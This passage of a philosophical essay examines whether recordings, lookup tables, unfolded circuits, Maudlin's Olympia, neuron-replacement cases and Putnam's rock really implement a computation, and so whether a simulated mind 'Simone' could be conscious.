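| Display wired to x | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | All inputs and outputs, while the wire holds |
| Recording | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | One run |
| Lookup table | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | All inputs and outputs |
| Unfolded circuit | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | All inputs and outputs up to its last step, and one-off internal interventions |

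### Registers, displays and recordings

A register is a physical part that holds a value until something overwrites it. At each step, the hardware copies register y into register x and writes the exclusive-or of the old x and the input into register y. If you change a register, everything afterwards changes as it would in the original. The registers could be silicon switches or memory cells, and Kanai and Ma allow any other stable medium. They claim only that this candidate has the same organisation as the original, not that it is conscious.

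The display is a lamp that is lit when x is 1. It shows the right output for every input, and if somebody changes x inside the machine, the lamp changes too. But if somebody forces the lamp off at step 2, it shows x again at step 3 and is lit at step 4, as it would have been anyway. If somebody cuts the wire, the lamp stops responding to x, while the machine carries on as before.

The display still fails if we add a second one, wired to y. The pair then shows the machine's complete state at every step and for every input. As long as nobody touches the displays, their readings even follow the machine's own rule, since the next reading on the x display is always the present reading on the y display. The mapping between the displays and the machine is one-to-one and commutes with the step, so by that standard the two are isomorphic. But forcing the x display to 0 at step 2 still makes no difference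 to step 4.

This seems to me the best reason to take the second half of the forum reply seriously. A real shadow lacks information and also doesn't run, so it is hard to tell which defect matters. The two displays have all the information but still don't run. A monitor showing every atom of Simone's brain as it moved would match her at least as well as the simulation does, but a computational functionalist would have no reason to regard it as a second Simone.

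A recording stores the sequence 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and plays it back whatever happens. Its outputs match the original's for the recorded run. If the first input is 0 instead of 1, the original outputs five zeros, but the recording still plays its two ones. Changing the third item in the recording to 0 leaves the fifth item at 1. The tape passes Salmon's test because a scratch on it stays there, but a scratch on one frame does not alter the next frame. A film of Simone's brain would have the same defect however detailed it was.

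Some philosophers doubt that what a system would have done with other inputs can affect what it experiences now. But even in the run that actually happens, the recording differs from the computation it matches, because none of its stored values produces a later one.

### Block's talking machine

A lookup table handles new inputs better than a recording does, because it stores an output for every possible history of inputs. The two-bit machine has 31 possible histories of up to four inputs, including the empty one at the start, and 2,097,151 of up to twenty. Given the inputs 1, 0, 0, 0, the table returns the output stored for that history, which is 1.

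The lookup table case goes back to an argument about intelligence. Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that could hold a typed conversation for an hour. People could type only finitely many strings of sentences in that time, so in principle an enormous team could list every string in which one side's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might use the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. Each time the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with the conversation so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence.

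Block also describes a version in which the programmers write a single reply to each possible remark, and the machine just follows the branches of a tree. Even if the interrogator had only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, a conversation of twenty turns would need about 10^60 replies. Nobody could build this, but Block's argument doesn't depend on building it. He thinks the ability to give sensible answers to anything would not be enough for intelligence, because this machine would have that ability and still have "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun.

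Block compares his machine with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies without being intelligent. The person at the other end of the radio has to hear the question before answering, but no signal from the interrogator ever reaches the machine's programmers. The radio is like the display, which is right only while the original is running, whereas the table is right because somebody worked out the answers beforehand. If filling in a table for Simone required running a full simulation of her for every possible history, a functionalist should say that those simulations had experiences, but that is no reason to think that looking up the answers later produces more experiences.

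The machine could do more than type. Block argues that sense organs could convert all their input into fine enough digital steps without changing a person's mental life, and that only finitely many sequences of stimuli would then be possible in a given time. A robot with a large enough table could therefore behave just as a person would in every situation.

One objection is that Block has given "intelligent" a new meaning, since we normally judge intelligence by what a system can do. He replies with the case of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but once we learn how he does it, we stop taking the games as evidence that he is brilliant. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against Block that the talking machine's lack of intelligence is apparent from its linguistic behaviour, so we need not appeal to the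 processes inside it. Even if Block is right, his conclusion is about thought and reason, and it would take further argument to show that the machine has no experiences.

Under intervention, the two-bit table fails less completely than the recording. If somebody overwrites the entry for the history 1, 0 with a 0, the output at step 2 becomes 0, but at step 4 the table uses the entry for 1, 0, 0, 0, which is still 1. However, the table also stores the inputs so far, and changing those does affect later outputs. If somebody changes the stored first input from 1 to 0 at step 2, the outputs from then on exactly match those of the original after the corresponding intervention.

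If we group the histories in an ideal table of unlimited length by the outputs that would follow for every possible continuation, we also get four groups, one for each state of the original, and the groups follow one another by the original's rule. Kanai and Ma defined functional states this way in an earlier theory called Canonical Functionalism, so they had to count the table as equivalent to the original. They now think the definition was incomplete because it was based only on inputs and outputs.

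The table has no part that does the job of x. To set x to 0 at step 2, an engineer would have to work out from the stored inputs whether x was already 0, and change the first input only if it wasn't. Kanai and Ma accept that a table would pass if it had parts that held and updated x and y, but they say it would then no longer be a mere table. That is fair, but the case against tables then needs an extra assumption, that the organisation has to be present in the system's parts as well as in groups of its states. The case against recordings doesn't need this assumption, because a recording's values don't produce one another at all.

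### The unfolded circuit

Another candidate is a circuit with a separate pair of parts for every time step. For a run of four steps, the parts are x₀, y₀, x₁, y₁ and so on up to x₄ and y₄, and wires lead from each pair only to the next. Each part gets its value only once. Engineers call such a circuit feedforward because signals never return to a part they have already passed through. The pair of registers is recurrent, which means it has loops.

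The unfolded circuit gives the same outputs as the original for all sixteen possible sequences of four inputs. It also passes the intervention test. Setting x₂ to 0 changes y₃ to 0 and so changes x₄, which is the output at step 4, to 0 as well. The circuit's earlier states produce its later ones, so it would be wrong to dismiss it along with the display and the recording.

The two systems respond differently when an intervention lasts. Suppose a fault holds y at 1 from step 1 onwards in the same run. In the pair of registers, the outputs become 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. In the circuit, holding y₁ at 1 changes nothing, because y₁ was already 1 and a different part, y₂, supplies the value at the next step. To reproduce the fault, you would have to hold y₁, y₂ and y₃ at 1 together. Kanai and Ma conclude that the interventions on the two systems don't match one-to-one, so the systems have different mechanisms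 despite their identical outputs. The circuit also stops at step 4, and a longer run would need a longer circuit.

It is less clear that this difference matters to a computational functionalist. A clerk who calculates Simone by hand could write each new state on a fresh sheet of paper, much like unfolding her, or could erase the old values and write the new ones in the same places. It would be odd if Simone's experiences depended on which method the clerk used. The comparison isn't exact, since the clerk persists through the calculation either way, but it suggests that someone who cares only about the computation should be willing to count the unfolded version.

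*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains how the answer could depend on what a theory means by recurrence. Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory holds that we see something consciously only when signals from later stages of visual processing return to earlier ones. If the theory is about the algorithm, the circuit presumably meets this requirement, since it applies the same rule repeatedly to the rule's own results. If the theory is about physical causal structure, the circuit fails because its later parts never constrain the earlier ones. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), a well-known survey of theories treats recurrent processing theory as compatible with computational functionalism only if the theory is about the algorithm.

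### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, used circuits of this kind against any theory that ties consciousness to causal structure. Their main targets were recurrent processing theory, read as a claim about physical connections, and integrated information theory. The latter assigns each system a number, φ, which measures how far the system's parts form an integrated whole. Any feedforward system has φ = 0, so the theory says that it is not conscious. Doerig and colleagues' argument has four premises:

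1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which it bases on people's reports of their experience.
2. For any recurrent system, there are feedforward systems with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can tell apart two systems with the same input-output function, unless it measures what happens inside them.
4. We can't assume from the start that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because that is what we are trying to find out.

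The second premise rests on theorems showing that feedforward and recurrent networks can both approximate any input-output function as closely as we like, though feedforward networks often need many more neurons. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) describes the match as perfect emulation. In practice, a feedforward network reached superhuman scores on Atari video games in 2013, and a recurrent network did the same in 2015.

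Suppose surgeons replace the recurrent part of a patient's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant. The implant receives and sends the same nerve signals, so the change doesn't affect the rest of the brain. The patient still says that the drizzle of the rain is music to her ears. If proponents of a causal structure theory accept that she hears the rain, then the structure was not necessary and the theory is false. If they deny it, no experiment based on her reports could support them. Doerig and colleagues conclude that such theories are either false or outside science. They count stimulating the brain directly with electrodes as another kind of input, so it would not solve the problem.

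They also run the argument in reverse. An engineer can insert a recurrent device with any φ into a feedforward network, then add a feedforward stage that cancels the device's effect on the outputs. The resulting network could report seeing a cat while, according to integrated information theory, it experiences the smell of ham.

Supporters of integrated information theory accept that systems can behave the same way but have different causal structures. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three systems that all count to eight in the same way and go through equivalent sequences of overall states. Their parts affect one another differently, so according to the theory they do not have the same experience.

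Kanai and Ma reply that the unfolding argument establishes only that the outputs are the same, whereas their toy machine shows that different mechanisms can produce identical outputs. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the matching outputs that the circuit must have whatever the original has, but I don't think it answers the point about testing. Doerig and colleagues already agree that the two systems differ inside. They ask how anyone could find out that this particular difference affects experience, and Kanai and Ma deliberately leave open whether it does.

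But the unfolding argument may count against more theories than Doerig and colleagues think. They exempt theories about functions, such as global workspace theory, which says that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems, and they sketch a feedforward network that still broadcasts. However, a big enough lookup table would produce the same reports without broadcasting anything. By the same four premises, no experiment could show that the table lacks consciousness, so global workspace theory would also be either false or untestable, as would any other theory that requires more than the right outputs. That is a reason to doubt one of the premises, and the fourth looks the weakest. We may have to start from reports, but once a theory has predicted them well in people, we might reasonably use it to interpret measurements of what happens inside other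 systems.

*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* reports that critics have challenged the premises on practical, methodological and philosophical grounds. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) defend the premises in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*. They argue that integrated information theory makes consciousness powerless, because its level and content could vary without changing what anyone says. We could then no longer trust reports of experience, although the theory takes its axioms from them. This is a serious problem for the theory, and anyone who denies that the lookup table is conscious faces a milder version of it, because the table would produce seemingly sincere reports of experiences it doesn't have.

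### A scan in a file

A static brain scan is the simplest example of storing a brain's state without running it. Suppose a scanner records the position of every atom in Simone's brain, and everything else needed to specify its state, in a file that nobody opens. The file may contain as much information about that moment as the simulation's starting state does, and far more than her shadow does. A real scan would contain less. A connectome, for instance, maps the connections between neurons but may leave out which neurons were firing.

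The file passes Salmon's mark test, because a corrupted byte stays corrupted even if nobody touches the file again. So the ability to carry a mark can't be what makes something a running computation. The corrupted byte has no effect on any other byte. A two-bit equivalent is a card that says "x = 1, y = 0" with the machine's rule printed underneath. If you change the 1 to a 0, the card will say "x = 0, y = 0" from then on, but nothing on it applies the rule.

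Kanai and Ma exclude a static connectome file because it doesn't physically carry out the dynamics it describes. If somebody loads the file into a simulation program, the computer uses the same data as a starting state and calculates the next state from it. A corrupt byte can then change which simulated neurons fire, and perhaps what the simulated Simone says.

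## Whether unused machinery and replaced neurons matter

The case against recordings rests partly on what a system would have done if a state or an input had been different. But many people find it hard to believe that this could affect what the system experiences. They don't see why Simone's toothache now should depend on how she would have answered a question that nobody asked.

### Olympia

In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) turned this doubt into an argument against computational functionalism. Suppose a program produces an experience when run on a certain input. An ordinary machine called Klara runs the program using water troughs as its memory, with a full trough for 1 and an empty one for 0. Klara's next move depends on the program and the contents of the troughs. Since nothing in the run is random, an engineer can work out beforehand which troughs Klara will visit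 and what will happen at each.

The engineer then builds a second machine, Olympia, with its troughs laid out in the order Klara visited hers. An arm travels along the row and does to each trough what Klara would have done. The arm doesn't consult a program and would do the wrong thing with any other input, so at this stage Olympia does little more than replay a single run of Klara.

Maudlin next attaches many spare copies of Klara, each stopped at the point the program should have reached by a given step. If the water in a trough is not at the expected level, a linkage stops the arm and the copy for that step takes over. Olympia now responds correctly to every input. On the input it actually receives, every level is as expected, so the copies never move. If somebody jams the linkages, Olympia can no longer handle other inputs, but the arm and the water move exactly as before.

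This creates a conflict between three claims:

1. Two systems with exactly the same physical activity over some period have the same experiences during it.
2. Running the right program is enough for an experience.
3. An arm passing over a row of troughs, with nothing else going on, does not produce that experience.

With the copies attached, Olympia seems to be running the program, so by the second claim it is conscious. Jamming the linkages changes none of the activity, so by the first claim Olympia is still conscious afterwards, which contradicts the third claim.

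A functionalist could give up the third claim and accept that the bare arm and troughs are conscious. But if other inputs don't matter, running a program becomes very easy. Mallah, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, points out that any set of inert bits could then count as the output of a logical calculation. Most replies to Maudlin therefore either reject the claim about activity or deny that Olympia was running the program.

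### Must a part do something to count?

Mallah rejects the claim about activity. He admits that nobody can check by experiment whether anything other than their own brain is conscious, so he answers one intuition with another. To him, if-then relationships and feedback loops seem like the sort of thing that matters for consciousness, and they can depend on parts that are never used. He adds that an idle part still obeys the laws of motion, even when the forces on it cancel out, and so still has if-then properties. This is also true of a brick resting on top of Olympia. The copies of Klara differ from the brick in what they would do if a water level were wrong, and Maudlin's critics and supporters disagree about whether that matters.

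Mallah thinks some idle parts don't matter. He imagines a computer in a "straightjacket", an external monitor that would correct the computer if it ever departed from a fixed sequence of states. The computer never departs from the sequence, so the monitor never acts on it. The computer and monitor together would respond wrongly to almost any change. But the computer on its own is normal, so Mallah leaves the monitor out of the mapping and treats the monitor's actions as inputs that happen to change nothing. If the computer would have been conscious without the monitor, it presumably still is. He takes a similar view of a computer with a fuse that would blow in certain states. It can't finish every calculation, but it may be close enough to one that can.

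Mallah also describes a case where this generosity would go too far. One row of switches holds an input, and another holds a default output that happens to be correct for that input. Somebody claims that the switches compute the answer because Bob would come by and correct the output if the input were different, but Bob isn't coming. Mallah calls this a trivial computation, since anyone could map any bits anywhere to the default output. Ignoring the monitor still leaves a working computer, but Olympia with its linkages jammed is much like the switches, because nothing that remains when we ignore the copies of Klara computes anything.

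Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, looks instead at what causes the machine's activity. In a real computation, the input and earlier states actively help to produce later ones. In Olympia, a trough with the right amount of water just doesn't set off the linkage, and the arm would have done the same thing without the linkage. On this view, Olympia doesn't run the program even with the copies attached, so jamming the linkages can't take away an experience that the program was producing.

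Klein (2008), in *Dispositional Implementation Solves the Superfluous Structure Problem*, revises the account of running a program to require only that the parts in use exercise the right dispositions, as a sugar lump exercises its solubility when it dissolves. A system can therefore run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them, and doesn't need spare structure for the other inputs.

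Suppose one part of the two-bit machine from the discussion of recordings copies x into y when the input is 0, and another part flips it when the input is 1. Only the first input in that run was 1, so the machine doesn't use the second part after the first step, and an engineer could then remove it without changing the rest of the run. The machine could no longer respond properly to an input of 1, but setting x to 0 at step 2 would still change the output at step 4, because x still determines the next y. So a system can lose its responses to other inputs without becoming a recording.

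Kanai and Ma require a system to behave correctly across the whole range of inputs. They answer Olympia by adding that the part responsible for a counterfactual must also be active in the actual run. The copies of Klara are inactive, so they can't turn a recording into a computation. The flipper is harder because it is also inactive after the first step, yet without it the machine fails the requirement about other inputs. Kanai and Ma could say that removing an inactive part stops the computation, which is the result that made Olympia puzzling. Or they could say that the machine is still running the program on the inputs it gets, which would move them to something like Klein's view.

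They might fall back on a narrower requirement, that the next state must depend on the present one through parts that are in use, but ordinary electronics poses a problem for this too. A common way to copy a bit x uses two switches. One connects the output to a high voltage when x is 1, and the other connects it to a low voltage when x is 0. While x is 1, the switch for 0 stays open and does nothing. Without it the output would still be 1, but setting x to 0 would no longer bring the output down. If a rigid rod linked the registers instead, it would push in one case and pull in the other, so the part that would change the output if x changed would always be in use. The narrower requirement could therefore make Simone's toothache depend on whether her simulator used rods or switches, which would be strange.

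Barnes's account handles the switches better. When x is 1, it closes the switch that sets y to 1, whether or not the other switch is there. Nothing similar happens in a recording. If this is right, we can rule out recordings without supposing that unused responses matter. But the account assumes we can explain what it is for one state to produce another without mentioning what would otherwise have happened, and philosophers who define causation by counterfactuals will doubt that.

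### Fading qualia

Olympia is so odd that intuitions about it may be unreliable. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) starts with a normal brain and changes it gradually to argue that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. By functional organisation, Chalmers means the number of parts, the states each can be in, and how each part's state depends on earlier states and inputs. The grain must be fine enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave.

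His argument tries to reduce the opposite view to absurdity:

1. Suppose that a silicon robot has the same functional organisation as a person watching a basketball game, but experiences nothing.
2. Surgeons could turn the person into the robot by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same job. The organisation stays the same throughout.
3. Somewhere along the way, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.
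4. If it vanishes suddenly, then replacing a single neuron, or perhaps a few molecules within one, removes a whole field of vivid experience. No known law of nature has a jump like that, and any particular place for it would be arbitrary.
5. If it fades, there is someone in the middle, called Joe, who sees tepid pink where he used to see bright red, and hears a distant rumble instead of a roaring crowd. Joe still says that the uniforms are bright red. He is rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything he is experiencing.
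6. Both outcomes are very implausible, so the robot probably has experiences after all.

Chalmers accepts that fading qualia may be logically possible and argues only that they are unlikely in the actual world.

In John Searle's earlier version of such a case, the patient realises with horror that he is going blind as the chips go in, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that no part of the brain could be having this horror, since the remaining neurons are doing what they always did and Searle would hardly attribute the new beliefs to the chips. Some real patients are blind and deny it, but Chalmers thinks their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's is not. He also rejects the complaint that his argument is the old puzzle about removing grains from a heap of sand, because that puzzle ignores the cases in between, while he allows for them and argues that they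 would be bizarre.

If the argument works, it applies to much more than silicon. Tiny people could take over the neurons' jobs, then each do the work of several neurons and keep written records, until one person was doing everything with marks on paper. Chalmers says that if the causal organisation survives, the same reasoning suggests that the system has experiences, though the person doing the work wouldn't have them. This is a direct argument against simplicio's premise that the pencil-and-paper Simone feels nothing.

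Chalmers's companion argument, about "dancing" qualia, includes an example of idle machinery. Suppose that silicon gave people blue experiences where neurons gave them red ones. Surgeons could install a silicon backup for one part of a person's brain, with a switch to swap between the two, and the person's experience would flip back and forth without the person noticing. Chalmers thinks this absurd. He also assumes that, before anyone flips the switch, the backup makes no difference to experience, so that its owner "might as well have eaten it". This shows how naturally a functionalist can treat some idle hardware as irrelevant, but it doesn't settle the case of Olympia, because the backup can't affect the brain until somebody outside connects it, while the copies of Klara would take over by themselves.

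### Bishop's clockwork robot

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, adapts the fading argument to attack functionalism. He begins with a machine Alan Turing described, a wheel that cycles through three positions, moving once a second unless a brake is on. The full rules specify what happens in each position for either input, brake on or brake off. But if we know in advance that the brake will stay off for the next seven seconds, the wheel can only go 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1, and we could remove the rules for the brake without changing that sequence.

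Bishop imagines a robot that supposedly has experiences because of its program. It is looking at a red square and keeps reporting the colour. He deletes the sequences of states that the robot never enters, one branching point at a time, until only a single unbranching sequence is left. If the original robot experienced bright red and the final one experiences nothing, then at some stage the robot's experience must have changed because of the deletion of states it was never going to enter. Bishop finds that implausible and concludes that the two robots have the same experience. He also argues that almost any physical system can supply a single sequence of states, so functionalism would imply that experience is everywhere.

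Chalmers had objected that the cases differ because the silicon brain in his own argument stays sensitive to its inputs, while Bishop's final robot does not. Bishop replies by imagining that the link to the original robot's camera breaks, and the memory that holds the camera's image is stuck on a red square. The robot would then report a red square whatever was in front of it, but surely it would still experience red.

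This is a good reply if Chalmers's point was about the outside world. People in vivid dreams are also fairly insensitive to the room around them. But the robot with the stuck image still has all its internal connections, so a change to the stored image, or to any later stage, would have its usual effects. The deletions remove those connections too. Another response to Bishop, *counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, accepts the consequence he finds implausible. It argues that if computationalism is true, we can't find the physical basis of an experience by looking only at what is happening at the time and ignoring the system's dispositions.

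Mallah restates the challenge by replacing a brain's neurons rather than deleting unused states. Surgeons gradually swap each neuron for a device that plays back a fixed series of outputs. The outputs are right for the signals the device actually receives, but it would produce them whatever signals it received. Eventually, recordings have replaced the whole brain. If gradual replacement preserves experience, the recordings must be as conscious as the brain was.

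This version damages the brain's organisation more than it appears to. In the two-bit machine, replacing y with a player that produces 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 leaves the run unchanged. But setting x to 0 at step 2 no longer affects step 4, because the player supplies the next y regardless. One replacement has broken the loop that joined the two parts. A functionalist can therefore say that Chalmers's chips preserve what matters and the players don't. This explains why a functionalist would want to treat the cases differently, but not what happens to experience as players replace the neurons. Someone halfway through the replacement will still insist that the uniforms are bright red, as Joe did.

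### The partial brain

Mallah finds four assumptions in any argument of this kind:

- The rest of the brain goes on working as before.
- The person can't take mental note of any change in consciousness that the replacements cause.
- Since the person can't notice a change, there isn't one.
- Consciousness doesn't vanish suddenly after a certain number of replacements.

Mallah thinks a functionalist should not conclude that nothing has changed just because the mind notices no change. A mind could notice a change that made no difference to the brain only if the mind were separate from the brain. He finds a sudden disappearance of consciousness as implausible as Chalmers does.

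To show that the inference fails, Mallah asks what would happen if the surgeons removed neurons and put nothing in their place. Wherever a missing neuron would have sent a signal to the rest of the brain, an outside source supplies exactly the same signal. For simplicity, he supposes that the signals are right by extraordinary luck. With an artificial brain, an engineer might be able to predict them.

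The remaining part receives the same signals as before, so it behaves the same way. The surgeons continue until only a few neurons remain, and then none. Mallah says that the last scrap of brain is not complex enough to support thought, so the original experience can't have survived intact. Once the visual system is gone, it would be absurd to say that the person's colour vision is unaffected. Yet the person can never make a mental note of any loss, because the parts that would do so are either missing or behaving exactly as they would have anyway. If the speech areas are among the last to go, they will still produce a cheerful description of the basketball game.

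So an experience can shrink without the remaining brain registering it. Mallah then fills the gaps with parts that supply the right signals but can't support consciousness. The normal tissue is in the same condition as before, so on his view it has the same partial experience. The playback devices might be such parts. If so, a brain gradually filled with them could lose its experience without its owner noticing. Bishop's kind of argument doesn't rule this out.

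Nothing in Chalmers's original argument rules it out either. If silicon chips could do a neuron's job but couldn't support consciousness, the remaining neurons would again be in the same condition as the partial brain. Mallah accepts this and says that functionalism loses one of the arguments in its favour. The partial brain shows that we can't find out whether chips have experience by asking whether the patient would notice, but it doesn't show that chips lack experience, any more than it shows that players do.

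Mallah thinks there are other reasons to doubt that we judge our own experience well. For instance, people see much less detail at the edge of their vision than at the centre, and rarely notice. Expecting the mind to notice every change in itself may mean imagining a little observer inside it, watching the experiences.

Chalmers could answer that the case doesn't conflict with his claim that unimpaired, rational people are generally right about their experiences, because someone with half a brain isn't such a person. Joe, by contrast, has a complete set of working parts. But this depends on what counts as impairment. Mogensen reports that Ned Block suggests Joe is impaired, because the processes he uses to introspect are misfiring. Chalmers calls Joe healthy because his functional organisation is intact, and Block objects that this begs the question. A critic who thinks the chips can't support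 consciousness will say that Joe has a serious deficit with no functional symptoms.

### Vagueness in place of fading

Mogensen resists the fading argument without supposing that anybody is wrong about their experience. He argues on behalf of someone who thinks that consciousness is a kind of brain activity and so requires biological tissue. It is surely vague how much of a system must be living tissue for its activity to count as brain activity. So as chips replace neurons, it becomes less and less clear that the person is having the original vivid experience, until it is clear that they are having none. Throughout, it is clear that they are not having any other experience, such as a dimmer one.

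Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point it becomes unclear whether the pedestal still holds a bronze of Aristotle, but it never holds a bronze of somebody else. Similarly, it is indeterminate whether Joe is seeing bright red or nothing at all, but he is not determinately seeing pale pink. No single chip marks the end of experience, and nobody who is determinately conscious is mistaken about what their experience is like.

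Joe may still claim to be definitely conscious when he isn't. Mogensen replies that anyone who denies that the robot is conscious already accepts that it would make the same claim falsely. And we have no uncontroversial cases of borderline consciousness that could show us how reliable such claims are when people are borderline conscious.

Many philosophers, including Chalmers, feel that there can't be borderline cases of consciousness. Mogensen answers that evolution proceeded from single cells to people by small steps, which makes a sharp boundary hard to believe. He also considers the theory that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't discover. On that theory, some particular neuron makes the difference between vivid experience and none, but he argues that this need not be mysterious. If you write "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly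 each time, the writing gets fainter but the socks it describes stay just as bright. When the writing finally becomes illegible, the description of bright socks disappears all at once. An experience might degrade in the same way while the scene it presents stays vivid to the end.

The argument also has to work if the surgeons replace the neurons in a different order. Suppose they begin with all and only the neurons that carry visual information. It would be natural to say that Joe has now lost his vision but still hears the crowd, in which case he is badly wrong about his own experience when he talks about the uniforms. Mogensen avoids this by assuming that conscious brain activity is holistic, so that the activity carrying sound is conscious only because it belongs to a larger pattern that binds everything together. If the whole pattern still counts as brain activity, Joe has the complete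 original experience. If it doesn't, he has none of it. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, it is also indeterminate whether he has each part of the experience. People blinded by brain damage keep their other experiences, but in their case the overall pattern has changed and no longer includes visual information.

This is the most doubtful step, and Mogensen admits that holism is controversial. He points out that Chalmers accepts a form of it. Some of the best evidence against it comes from theories such as Lamme's, on which activity in the back of the brain can be enough for seeing. If Lamme is right, people may often have experiences they can't report, so there is less reason to think that Joe's mistakes are impossible. Mogensen allows that there may be a way to reject holism and keep Chalmers's assumption about introspection.

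Holism also conflicts with Mallah's account of the partial brain. Mallah thinks that when the visual system is gone, the rest of the brain keeps the rest of the experience. On Mogensen's view, the remaining tissue has no experience unless it still belongs to a suitable overall pattern, and it is unclear whether tissue receiving signals from outside does. Either way, the remaining tissue behaves as before although the original experience has gone, which is enough to support Mallah's claim that unchanged behaviour in what is left does not guarantee unchanged experience.

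Mogensen aims to defend biological theories, but a functionalist could use the same strategy against the playback neurons. Each player breaks a few more of the connections by which one state produces the next, and there may be no exact number at which the brain stops carrying out its computation. Halfway through the replacement, it could be indeterminate whether the computation is still going on, and so whether there is any experience. The functionalist would need a counterpart to holism, since otherwise the computation might split into smaller ones, each with its own share of the experience. But the mere possibility of this indeterminacy is enough to block the inference that a box of recordings is conscious because a working brain is.

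## Mappings that do the computing themselves

Besides drawing the shadow analogy, simplicio complained that outsiders supply the meaning of the computer's zeros and ones. According to *Consciousness of simulations and uploads*, the same zeros and ones might be read as a five-day weather forecast for a city that doesn't exist.

It is easy to read Simone's output that way. Suppose she answers "yes". In the usual code for text, which gives each letter eight bits, her answer is

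01111001 01100101 01110011

Somebody who would rather have a forecast can flip the bits wherever this list has a 1:

00001010 00010000 00011101

The result is the code for "sun", and a different list would give "fog". But the list is as long as the message, and whoever writes it has to decide on the forecast first, so the forecast comes entirely from the list.

That settles the case of a one-word forecast, but philosophers have made the same complaint about whole computations. *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* gives a recent version: experience can't be computation, because computation is part of our description of a system and experience is part of the system itself. This argument would be hard to reject if we could read any program into any object.

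### A rock that runs every program

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states and a fixed rule for moving between them. Chalmers (1996) sets out the proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* and tries to repair the idea of implementation.

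Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep disturbing it, so Putnam assumes that it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Call the states it passes through in the first minute s₁, those in the second minute s₂, and so on up to s₇. Now let A mean "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and let B mean "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". The rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, like a machine that alternates between two states. We can instead map s₁ through s₇ onto 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2 to get the four-state counter. With finer slices of time and a much longer list, the rock could go through every state of the simulated Simone.

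In 1990 John Searle argued that, under the right interpretation, his wall was running the word processor WordStar. He concluded that computation is relative to an observer. Putnam concluded that computational functionalism can't be the foundation for a theory of mind, because it would imply that a rock has a mind.

Chalmers doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would rule out such mappings, so he doesn't rely on the objection that "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" isn't a natural state of a rock. In an ordinary computer, too, a huge number of different electrical conditions all count as 1.

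He objects instead that Putnam matched only what happened to happen. In a real implementation, the system has to go from A to B however it got into A, and the rock might not have done so if a lorry had driven past at 12:03. Putnam did argue that the rock's state determines what follows, but he had to include the outside influences on it during the following minutes. The automaton may also have states that it never enters in this run, and Putnam's mapping assigns nothing to them. So Chalmers requires the right behaviour in counterfactual states too. (Whether counterfactuals can matter to experience is the dispute over Olympia. Here they only help to determine what a system is running.)

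### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows that a system can meet this requirement with only a clock and a dial. The clock moves through an endless series of states whatever happens around it, and the dial stays wherever somebody sets it. Marks on the rock could serve as the dial, and perhaps radioactive decay could serve as the clock.

Suppose an automaton has three states, A, B and C. A leads to B, and both B and C lead to A. In the actual run it starts in A, so it never enters C.

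| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 (actual setting) | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | A | B | A |

If the dial had been at 2 when the clock was at 1, the system would have been in C and would then have gone to A, as the rule requires. The mapping now matches every transition, including the one that never happens. By the same method, anything with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input.

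Chalmers attributes this to the use of automata without input, which can only follow a fixed sequence of states from wherever they start. He thinks a person who could function in only one way would be a wind-up toy. Input makes the mapping harder to construct, because the same state must lead to different successors depending on the input, while a clock advances the same way regardless. But a mapping is still possible if the system also records every input so far. Each input history then has its own physical state, which we can map to the state the automaton would have reached.

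The results are strange. Imagine a program that checks whether each number it receives is prime, then outputs 0 either way. A device that outputs 0 without checking anything would implement this program if it had a dial and kept a list of its inputs. For the same reason, two people who behaved alike would have to be mentally alike if they both carried a video camera and a dial.

### States with separate parts

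Chalmers's remedy is to describe a state as a list of parts, just as a brain's state can be described by listing what each neuron is doing. He calls a machine with states of this kind a combinatorial state automaton. To implement one, a system must have a different physical region for each part, and it must follow the automaton's transition rules for every combination of the parts' values.

This rules out running the earlier two-bit machine, whose next x is its present y, on two clocks and two dials, with one clock and dial in a region for x and the other pair in a region for y. If the dial for y had been in a different position, x should have been different at the next step, but it wouldn't have been, because nothing passes between the regions. Searle's wall presumably fails in the same way, since its parts don't depend on one another as the parts of WordStar do. This account still works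 for people who are blind, deaf and paralysed, because their neurons affect one another even if little gets in or out.

Chalmers accepts that computation depends on an observer in a weak sense. Most systems implement several automata, and we can choose which one to talk about. One computer might run a weather forecast and a simulated brain at the same time, but whether it is running either doesn't depend on the observer.

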